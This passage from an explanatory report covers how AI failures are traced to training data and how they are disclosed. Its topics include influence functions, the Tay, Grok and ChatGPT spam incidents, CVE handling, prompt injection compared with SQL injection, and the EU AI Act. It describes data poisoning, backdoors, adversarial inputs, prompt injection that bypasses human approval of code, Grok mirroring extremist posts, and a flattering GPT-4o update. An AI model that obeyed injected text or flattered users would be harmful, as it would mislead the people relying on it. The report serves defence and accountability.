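Influence functions are much harder to compute for language models. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum, which it usually doesn't. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

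In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether three attribution methods give high scores to the training sentences a model learned from. They first removed sentences with a particular grammatical pattern from the training data and retrained small models to confirm that the models had learned the pattern from those sentences. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%.

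Facts were also difficult to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. The method may still be right, because models may learn facts partly from scattered mentions. But an investigator who assumed that the top-ranked sentences caused a bad output could blame harmless documents, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame".

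Their retraining results also show that an average can mislead. When they removed the sentences behind the facts the Wikipedia model had learned and retrained it, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. These figures imply that the original model answered about 660 correctly. The retrained model lost 261 of those and gained roughly 160 others, in some cases because a competing wrong answer was no longer in the data. The roughly 400 facts it retained may have had other support in the text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

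A convincing retraining test needs several runs without the suspect data, and comparison runs that leave out the same amount of randomly chosen data. This takes a lot of compute even for small models. The retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Attribution works better on short training runs. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model, on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. Their best method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the real effects of removing those passages, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Their software also ran on a 110-billion-weight model using four GPUs, but that test measured speed and covered only 512 passages. They checked accuracy on models of up to 7 billion weights. For now, attribution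 can give useful evidence about a small fine-tuning set, but for a whole pretraining corpus it mainly helps investigators choose which data to examine.

Different methods of tracing an output to its training data can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An investigator should therefore choose the methods before seeing any results, and report the results from all of them.

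### Why the data rarely reveal intent

Even when investigators find the responsible data, they may not know whether somebody damaged it on purpose. The evidence changes the odds of a deliberate act as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(data if deliberate) / P(data if accidental)

A careful attacker imitates ordinary data, so the pattern in the data is almost as likely in an accident as in an attack. Suppose 1 in 100 such faults is deliberate, and the pattern is twice as likely in an attack. The odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 2:99, which is still only a 2% probability. If records also show that all the suspect documents came from accounts opened on the same day, and this is 1,000 times as likely in an attack, the odds become 2,000:99, or about 95%.

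The decisive evidence in this example is a provenance record, which shows where the data came from, who supplied it and when. Such a record is not always necessary, because hundreds of documents that pair the same meaningless string with the same strange behaviour would be hard to explain as an accident.

### Tay and its users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter in March 2016, and it was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and company vice president Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability within 24 hours of the launch. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Lee also admitted Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" in preparing for this kind of attack. By this account, the attack and the oversight both pass the counterfactual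 test, because the attack depended on the oversight, which did no damage until users exploited it.

The kind of attack is less clear. According to PCWorld, Lee did not explain how it worked. Many outsiders believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both parroted their words and learned them. Parroting would make the messages adversarial inputs. If Tay also learned from them and later offended other people, they were data poisoning as well. Microsoft could have tested whether Tay had learned from the messages by sending the same harmless messages to a copy from before the launch and a copy from after the attack. If only the later copy gave offensive replies, Tay had learned from the attack.

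### Two explanations from xAI

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Rerunning the same questions with the old prompt could test whether the change caused the answers, but only a record of who edited the prompt, and with whose permission, could show that the change was unauthorised. If an employee violated company policy by editing the prompt to make Grok push a political claim, the edited prompt was an adversarial input.

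On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed outdated code in an update that had been active for 16 hours. xAI said the code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the update had added an old instruction to the system prompt, and this instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts.

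On this account, the instruction and the extremist posts were both necessary to produce the bad output. The people who wrote the posts may have been writing only for other people, in which case the posts were not retrieval poisoning. Any posts written to provoke Grok were adversarial inputs.

xAI also said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. If the behaviour stopped when xAI removed the code, the code was necessary, but the model's own tendencies may have been necessary too. To rule them out, xAI would have to give the same instruction and posts to other models and get similar results. Musk himself said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which sounds like a fault in the model. On the day of the incident xAI had also spoken of updating the model, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's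 xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

### Gambling adverts in ChatGPT

In early 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, began finding fragments of Chinese gambling adverts in its messages and code. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 described the problem on OpenAI's forum in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, and other users added logs. Similar fragments appeared in the titles of ordinary ChatGPT conversations from August. OpenAI's support staff had said in July that they knew of the problem and expected a future model update to fix it, but a forum thread about such titles was still active in late November.

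Users ran some of the tests themselves. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a user reported not using web search and finding nothing suspicious in the system prompt. If that is right, neither retrieved pages nor a tampered system prompt caused the adverts. The adverts stopped after this user removed two settings that control tool use, but the user removed both at once and did not report how many attempts followed. Another user repeated a task on an earlier Codex model and saw no Chinese text, but others reported the adverts with GPT-5.2-Chat and, in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, with GPT-5.4, so the fault was not confined to one version.

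The main research on the phrases predates these reports. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, studied the token vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Developers build such a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pieces of text that most often appear side by side. Spam sites repeat the same slogans so often that a whole slogan can become one token. Zhang and colleagues classified 46.6% of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters as polluted. Over 40% of these long tokens referred to gambling or pornography, although Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, gives that figure in the published conference version as 23%.

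GPT-4o explained only 43.7% of the polluted tokens correctly, compared with 88.0% of normal ones. Zhang and colleagues infer that the training data contained a lot of spam, but they acknowledge that they can't verify this without access to OpenAI's data. Their experiments also began with a person typing a polluted token, whereas the users in 2026 hadn't typed any.

No public evidence establishes what caused the adverts. The vocabulary dates from May 2024, but the wave of complaints began in January 2026. If the newer models still use that vocabulary, it alone cannot explain the adverts.

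The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) suggests a second cause in its article on the conversation titles, *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026). It proposes that the model sometimes fails to stop after finishing a title and then picks from tokens it has barely learned, many of which are spam. This would also explain why some titles end in stray symbols or words from other languages. OpenAI could test the idea by blocking the spam tokens and replaying the same conversations. If other junk appeared in the same place, the failure to stop would be a separate fault, and the vocabulary would determine only what the junk looked like.

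The two accounts disagree about whether the models learned from the spam. Zhang and colleagues think it was present in pretraining but largely absent from later stages, while ifanr thinks developers removed most of it before training the model itself. Searching the pretraining data would help settle this, but only OpenAI can do it. The spammers repeated their slogans on purpose, presumably to attract gamblers and search engines. Without evidence that they were also trying to influence a model, any damage to the training data counts as data corruption rather than data poisoning.

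## How these incidents differ from software vulnerabilities

Users who found gambling adverts in ChatGPT's output had to compare notes in forum threads to work out which models had the fault. By contrast, anyone who finds an ordinary security bug can report it through an established procedure, which usually produces a public identifier, a list of affected versions and a fix.

### From a bug to a patch

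Most software vulnerabilities begin as programming mistakes. For example, a web shop might copy whatever a visitor types into a database command, so that a specially worded name makes the database release its customer list. A researcher who discovers this reports it privately to the software's maker, whose programmers fix the faulty lines with a *patch*, a small change to the code. The researcher keeps quiet until the patch is ready or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. This practice, called *coordinated disclosure*, gives the maker time to repair the fault before criminals learn of it.

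The bug also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE has managed since 1999. More than 530 organisations can issue these numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Anyone requesting a number has to describe the type of vulnerability, the vendor and the affected code, as NIST explains, and the number stays reserved until the details are complete. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the number is meant to let different parties be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability.

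*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes three further systems that developed around CVE. One gives products standard names, so that a security team can check whether it runs an affected product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the underlying mistakes. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10.

CVSS measures harm as a loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) or availability (A). In the simplest case, version 3.1 calculates the impact as

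impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

where each letter is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If an attacker can read the web shop's customer list but not change it, C is 0.56 and the impact is 3.6. The scorer then adds up to 3.9 points for how easy the attack is, which gives 7.5 if anyone on the internet can do it. But if C, I and A are all zero, the whole score is zero, whatever other harm the fault does.

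### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit to violate a security property, such as confidentiality. A *flaw* is any unintended or harmful behaviour of a model, whether or not an attacker is needed to produce it. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an *incident* is an event in which a system's behaviour caused or contributed to harm.

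A résumé screener has a vulnerability if it obeys hidden text, and a flaw if it ranks women below equally qualified men. An employer who relies on its rankings without checking them creates a hazard. An incident occurs when a qualified woman loses an interview as a result.

Researchers define these terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and separates them only by who uses them, safety engineers or security professionals. Cattell and colleagues count unexpected behaviour as a flaw only if it falls outside the model's declared purpose and limits, so a slant that the builder openly intends would not qualify. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) follows cybersecurity practice and counts events that only *potentially* endanger a system as security incidents. Databases that use different definitions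 can therefore record different numbers of incidents from the same events.

### No faulty line to correct

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies four ways machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from traditional ones. Patches are harder to make, many systems are inherently vulnerable, a weakness may be specific to one user's model, and demonstrations of attacks are less useful in practice.

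The first difference is that data, rather than a programmer, shapes a model's behaviour. When a slight change to 10,000 brightness values in an image reverses a classifier's answer, no single weight is wrong. Bieringer and colleagues write that the weakness may come from polluted data, from weights that another company trained or from the surrounding code, and that it may be impossible to prove which.

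The CVE catalogue has dealt with such cases inconsistently. Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVE records that concerned machine-learning systems as such. One covered an email filter from the company Proofpoint that revealed enough about its scores for an attacker to build a copy. In another case, researchers found a way to get malware past Cylance's detector. CERT, a coordination centre for security reports, published a note about the fault, but it never received a CVE number.

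AI products also contain plenty of ordinary code, and the catalogue has long listed bugs in the software libraries that developers use to train and run models. Therefore, only some AI failures occur without a faulty line of code, and an investigator should check the code before ruling out a bug.

### When one example is not enough

A single crash can prove that a program has a bug, but a single mistake proves little about a model, because even good models are expected to make some. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is almost useless but a report of an easy, repeatable way to evade the filter is valuable. Some errors are unacceptable even once, so no single error threshold can apply to every case.

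Suppose a vendor promises that its malware detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless files. A customer who finds 15 false alarms among 10,000 harmless files has 5 more than expected, but chance alone would produce at least 15 about 8% of the time. With 150 false alarms among 100,000 harmless files, the error rate is the same, but the excess is about five standard deviations. Chance can't plausibly explain an excess that large, so the larger sample shows that the vendor's figure is wrong.

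The customer must also have chosen the files fairly. Anyone can make a model look bad by collecting only its failures, and a vendor can dismiss a sound report by claiming that the customer did this. Cattell and colleagues consider this problem especially serious for reports of bias, because an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model is biased or the files were selected unfairly. Faults in hosted models can also be hard to reproduce, because the vendor can change the model without telling anyone and the fault may be gone by the time somebody tests for it.

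Lohn and Hoffman argued that unreliability also limits attackers. A pattern painted on a missile launcher may fool a detector in most video frames, but one correct detection reveals the launcher. If the pattern works in 95% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it fools the detector in all of 100 frames is only 0.6%. But unreliability matters less to an attacker who needs just one success. If an injected instruction works in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that it works at least once in 100 attempts is 99.4%.

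Lohn and Hoffman thought attacks with adversarial inputs were impractical, so they recommended publishing more working demonstrations, which security teams need to test their own systems. Their examples mostly involved images and sensors, and their advice no longer suits language models. Job applicants already use hidden text with enough success to keep trying, and a working prompt is easy to copy.

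### Partial and costly repairs

A security team may have good reason to refuse a patch for an AI model, because the patch can reduce accuracy or make another attack easier. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers against images altered to fool them. The winning entry trained on more than a billion additional images and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, yet attacks still worked more than half the time. A defence that makes it harder to hide a tank in a picture may also make it easier to fake one where there is none.

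Retraining a model to fix a flaw was also expensive. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model for an estimated $4.6 million. Cost is less of an obstacle today because developers can correct many behaviours by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues, for example, largely removed a known backdoor with 50 to 100 examples. Developers of hosted models can also restore the old version for all users at once, which makers of ordinary software often can't do. OpenAI reversed its flattering GPT-4o update this way in about a day.

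Some traditional security flaws have also been hard to repair completely. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities, took a long time to fix, and the fixes slowed computers down. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because it still used old Windows systems that had no patch. Lohn and Hoffman suggest that AI users should expect situations like these exceptions, and put more effort into limiting damage and less into waiting for a complete repair.

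The usual 90-day delay before disclosing a vulnerability makes sense if a patch will arrive in that time. If no patch is possible, the delay leaves users exposed without their knowledge. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them to developers in batches, which would give everyone material for the next round of training without having to negotiate over each input separately.

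### Weaknesses that many models share

In ordinary software, a vulnerability usually belongs to particular versions of a particular product. Bieringer and colleagues point out that weaknesses in AI are generally independent of the model, since almost any classifier is vulnerable to crafted inputs. Recording that one more model has this weakness therefore adds no new information. They would prefer reports of which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice, and how.

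The third difference CSET lists seems to contradict this. Lohn and Hoffman say that a vulnerability can be unique to one user. For example, a phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, so a deceptive picture may unlock only that phone. The vendor then can't tell from version numbers who is at risk, or check every copy after a repair.

The two claims are compatible because one is about the general weakness and the other is about a particular attack. Crawford and colleagues found that some attacks on image classifiers transferred to other models and some did not. Differences between individual chatbots now come less from the weights, which millions of people share, than from each deployer's system prompt and tools. If an incident report names only the model, it may therefore be impossible to reproduce the incident.

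### Harm without an attacker

A CVE entry requires a weakness that somebody can exploit. A lender's model that rejects good applicants from one group harms people without any exploit or intrusion, as does an outdated sepsis model. Existing forms for AI incidents cover harm but leave out attacks. Bieringer and colleagues note that a common scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 29 fields about matters such as who suffered harm, but none about an attacker or the weakness they used.

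When there is no attacker, the main reason for secrecy also disappears. Coordinated disclosure delays publication so that criminals can't use the information. If a screener is biased and nobody is exploiting the bias, delay mostly keeps the people the screener harms from challenging its decisions. There may still be reasons for a short delay, such as letting the vendor check the statistics, but an automatic 90-day embargo would be hard to justify.

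### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

The web shop's bug at the start of this section is *SQL injection*, named after the language of database commands. Prompt injection looks similar because in both, a system treats an outsider's text as an instruction. David C calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025.

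A programmer can prevent SQL injection with a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives everything in one stream. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to ignore instructions in them, but this only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be completely prevented.

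He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that outsiders can always trick into misusing its authority. Developers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and use ordinary code to restrict what the system can do. For example, while it reads emails from strangers, it should have no more access to tools than a stranger would. Filters that look for known phrases do little, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Where the remaining risk is too high, the NCSC advises that a language model may be the wrong tool.

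SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on vulnerable code, and safer defaults became normal only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from the AI features that companies are adding now.

His argument is persuasive for systems that take actions, but restricting permissions does much less for a system that only gives answers. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop a planted comment that merely praises a fake product from influencing those answers.

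### The case for treating AI like other software

Some security specialists argue that AI does not need separate treatment. If customer data leaks, the customers suffer the same harm whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. On this view, a vulnerability exists whenever an attacker can violate a security property, and the mechanism matters only to the people who fix it.

Recent CVE records support this view. In 2024 the CWE list gained an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as a product building prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a case in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, where prompt injection let an attacker extract the contents of a private discussion.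 The record names the affected versions and the ones that fix it. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records a flaw that Amazon reported in August 2026 and that an ordinary upgrade fixes. A crafted prompt could bypass the step at which a person approves code before one of Amazon's agent tools runs it.

Both records concern the application around a model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers nearly always belong there. A model that misreads an altered picture is applying its weights as trained, so the fault lies with an application that accepts any input and uses any output without checking it. NVIDIA also asks whether a number would help users find and repair a particular product, which it would not if the record stated only that a model is open to attacks that work on all models. The AI working group of the CVE Board, which oversees the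 catalogue, took a similar view in draft guidance that located most issues in applications of models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

OpenAI (2025) issues CVE numbers for its own products and applies similar limits. Its policy excludes *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its rules, and *hallucinations*, invented statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI handles those reports through other channels. It also generally issues no number for faults on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install. The gambling adverts and the flattering update would therefore be unlikely to get CVE numbers, however many people they affected.

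One practical reason to keep the catalogue narrow is that it is already overloaded. Cybersecurity Dive describes a flood of reports, some completely inaccurate, and GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August 2026. Many of the new reports come from AI tools that search for ordinary bugs. Speakers at a forum in July told the CVE Program (2026) that duplicates and false alarms were wearing out the volunteers who maintain free software. They also stressed that a CVE number identifies a vulnerability but does not indicate how urgent it is. Adding thousands of statistical complaints about chatbots would make it harder to sort the reports.

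### Five cases

Neither view works well for all the causes described so far.

| Case | Attacker | Security property violated | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image | Yes | Integrity | Partial hardening, or a second sensor |
| Backdoor from a poisoned corpus | Yes | Integrity | Withdraw, correct or retrain the model |
| Planted forum comment | Yes | Integrity, but this is disputable | Remove the comment, or change how the system selects sources |
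| Biased screener nobody attacked | No | None in the usual sense | Correct the model, or stop using it |
| Drift | No | None in the usual sense | New data |

The perturbed image is a vulnerability under any definition that counts a wrong answer as a loss of integrity, but that label does not make it patchable. Giving each affected classifier a CVE number would record the same weakness thousands of times. It makes more sense to record the applications where the weakness matters, such as a car that relies on one camera. The record also has to include the mechanism, because it determines whether a second sensor would help.

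The backdoor fits the traditional process for software vulnerabilities best. One file of weights contains it and a clean copy does not, so users could identify the file to avoid by its CVE number. NVIDIA accepts deliberate poisoning as the one case where a model itself may warrant a CVE number, although it would often prefer to rely on checks of where data and weights came from. But if the poisoned data remains in a public corpus, withdrawing one model won't protect the next developer who trains on that corpus.

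The person who posted the planted comment may have used an ordinary account as the site allows, and the AI system searched and summarised as its makers intended. Nobody broke into anything, but someone outside the company chose the system's answer. A specialist who looks only at the outcome should call this a violation of integrity. The traditional process for handling vulnerabilities is still little help, because there is no faulty version to fix and the people best placed to act may be the forum's moderators.

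The claim that only the outcome matters is inconsistent, as the screener and drift show. Bieringer and colleagues cite an international standard that defines integrity as a system's accuracy and completeness. A biased or outdated model lacks accuracy, so by outcome alone both cases should qualify as vulnerabilities. The CVE definition excludes them only because it also requires that somebody can exploit the weakness, which is a condition about the cause. There are good reasons for a security catalogue to keep that condition, but the people these models harm then need somewhere else to report.

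### A procedure for flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose *coordinated flaw disclosure*, which starts with an extended *model card*, a public document about a model. In it, the vendor states the system's intent, such as producing images free of demographic bias, and includes figures that outsiders can check. The vendor also states the scope, including known problems that it can't or won't solve within a year.

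Someone who finds a flaw submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they conflict with the model card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the reporter. Software reruns the samples of an accepted flaw on later versions of the model, because a problem that training removed can return.

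This procedure would suit the biased screener well, because it replaces an argument about fairness with a check against a published figure. It would also suit drift if the card stated an accuracy and how long the vendor stood by it. Without an end date, the vendor could reply that the model still behaves as it did at release.

Vendors write the cards, so a company could weaken the process by promising little and excluding a lot. Cattell and colleagues describe the card of one Mistral model as too sparse for the process. They propose two safeguards. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that use comes within scope even if the vendor never planned it, and the panel can recommend publishing a serious problem that is still out of scope. Both safeguards depend on vendors accepting the panel's authority, and the proposal has no way to make them accept it.

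### What vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They found no disclosure policy or other reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The policies of those 48 often covered only a few types of problem, so the acceptance rates rest on small numbers:

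| Type of problem | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Policies accepted 91% of the problems that they defined by a violated security goal, such as access to another customer's data, and far fewer of those that concerned the content of a model's output. This broad pattern is more reliable than any one figure. The acceptance rate for adversarial examples would drop from 80% to 60% if a single vendor changed its policy, and the paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, although one in seven is 14%.

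Vendors gave several reasons for refusing to pay bounties. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Amazon saw no clear effect of hallucinations on security, and Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. These reasons are fair, but they don't settle who should receive the reports. OpenAI and seven other vendors offered a separate, unpaid reporting channel.

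Vendors sometimes fix AI vulnerabilities even when their policies never mention AI. The company behind the programming tool Cursor had such a policy, but it fixed a prompt injection vulnerability that let attackers run code. Severity ratings and rewards also vary. Of 33 reward programmes with public terms for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same pay scale as for other bugs and 13 had a separate one. Microsoft publishes its own severity table for AI, which covers some of what CVSS doesn't measure.

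Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Policies and academic security research both concentrated on technical weaknesses such as model theft and adversarial examples. Piao and colleagues say that most incidents concern content safety, but these two categories total 41%, a large share but not a majority.

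The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks, because the incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news reports. Journalists can spot an offensive chatbot reply more easily than a stolen model. Companies may fix technical weaknesses quietly, and successful attackers have no reason to publicise them. Even so, vendors are less likely to accept a report from a person who received a biased or false answer than from a researcher who extracted a model's weights.

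### One report for many recipients

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on developers to give outside researchers legal protection and better ways to report flaws. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an attempt to improve reporting. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and many AI researchers did not know which system to use. Someone who found a weakness in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

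FLARE-AI accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents through one form, which begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the flaw has already caused harm, and the second is whether somebody with bad intent could use it. Those answers determine the rest of the form, so a person reporting a biased chatbot doesn't have to describe an attacker. The third question is whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime.

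FLARE-AI's reporting form has six required fields and about 30 in its longest version. They cover details that many older forms leave out, such as the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. The software then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The reporter can keep the report or choose which developers, security agencies and incident databases to send it to. FLARE-AI stores no copy by default, which lowers the risk of someone stealing a central collection of unfixed weaknesses.

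The second question may be hard to answer usefully, because a person with bad intent could exploit almost any predictable flaw, including a bias. The form also can't supply the statistical evidence that a report of bias needs. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers and changed confusing parts, but they have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

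Its reach is also limited. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when it opened in July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It is meant for general-purpose AI, so a nurse who notices that a hospital's sepsis model has drifted would probably have to report the drift elsewhere. It also does not prepare the incident reports that some laws require companies to send to regulators.

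## What the law requires and who pays for harm

Companies write their own disclosure policies and can decide which reports of flaws to accept, but the law gives them less choice. Some statutes impose duties, such as checking training data, that apply before anything goes wrong, and other rules determine who pays after someone is harmed.

An invented case makes them easier to compare. A developer builds a tool that ranks job applicants and trains it partly on past hiring decisions bought from a data supplier. The supplier's data includes false records, planted by an outsider, that show qualified women as failures. An employer then uses the tool to rank 200 men and 200 women who, as groups, are equally well qualified.

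| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted by a clean version | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Shortlisted by the poisoned version | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Hired, at one in ten of those shortlisted | 10 | 6 |

The statistical parity difference (SPD) is 0.20, and women reach the shortlist at 0.6 times the rate of men, well below the four-fifths guideline. With the poisoned version, 20 fewer women were interviewed and about two fewer were hired than with the clean version. Rerunning the applications through a clean version could identify the women who missed an interview, but not which of them the employer would have hired.

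### Data quality and bias

In the EU, most preventive duties come from the AI Act of 2024, which lawmakers amended in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full text of the amending regulation. Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include CV-sorting software for recruitment, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*.

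The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to manage the data they use to train and test such systems, including where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what they are supposed to measure. Developers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. The data must suit the system's purpose and adequately represent the people it will assess. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

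Because of that last phrase, a developer must try to keep the data free of errors but does not have to guarantee it, so finding planted records would not by itself prove a breach. But Article 10 makes no exception for planted errors, and a developer who never checked the data could not excuse itself by blaming the attacker. In the hiring case, an authority would probably ask first for documentation of where the purchased decisions came from, and also ask whether anyone had compared the outcomes of men and women. That comparison might have revealed the gap but not the attack, because the planted records could look like ordinary past discrimination. The developer would have had to address the bias either way.

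The Act sets no maximum for SPD or any other measure of bias. Technical standards should eventually fill in such details, and a developer who follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

Testing for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. The new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use such data if nothing else would work, provided they keep the data secure, share it with nobody and delete it afterwards. It gives deployers the same permission because their actions can also cause bias, as the opening paragraphs of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain. It does not require deployers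 to test for bias. Sex and age are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so the employer in the example could compare men and women without relying on this permission.

### Robustness, feedback loops and attacks

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the finished system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. A model that was accurate on release and then drifted could therefore fail to meet this requirement. The developer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives customers a figure to check. But the hiring tool could meet its stated accuracy figure and still disadvantage women.

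*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines how these legal terms relate to research on distribution shift, feedback loops and attacks. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults that arise in a system or its surroundings. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. The hiring tool would create such a loop if it learned from the employer's new hires, because 10 of the 16 people in those records would be men. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a developer who releases a separately retrained version twice a year.

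Under paragraph 5, a system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who try to change what it produces, how well it works or what it is used for. The paragraph names data poisoning and adversarial examples as types of attack. The outsider in the hiring case clearly qualifies. A supplier who slanted its own data might not, because the developer had authorised it to provide the data, and the paragraph would not cover a developer who planted the slant itself.

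Paragraph 5 requires measures appropriate to the risks, not immunity to attack, which no developer could offer. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Article 10 still requires an examination for bias.

### When a deployer takes over the developer's duties

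An employer can become a provider under Article 25 without building an AI system. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), this happens when a deployer puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose. An employer who asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could fall into the last category and would then have to meet the duties in Articles 10 and 15 itself.

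The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the developer did not foresee in its original assessment of the system and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If that assessment covered a built-in feature for training the hiring tool on the customer's own records, an employer that used the feature would probably not become a provider, but it might if it retrained the tool in a way the developer never planned.

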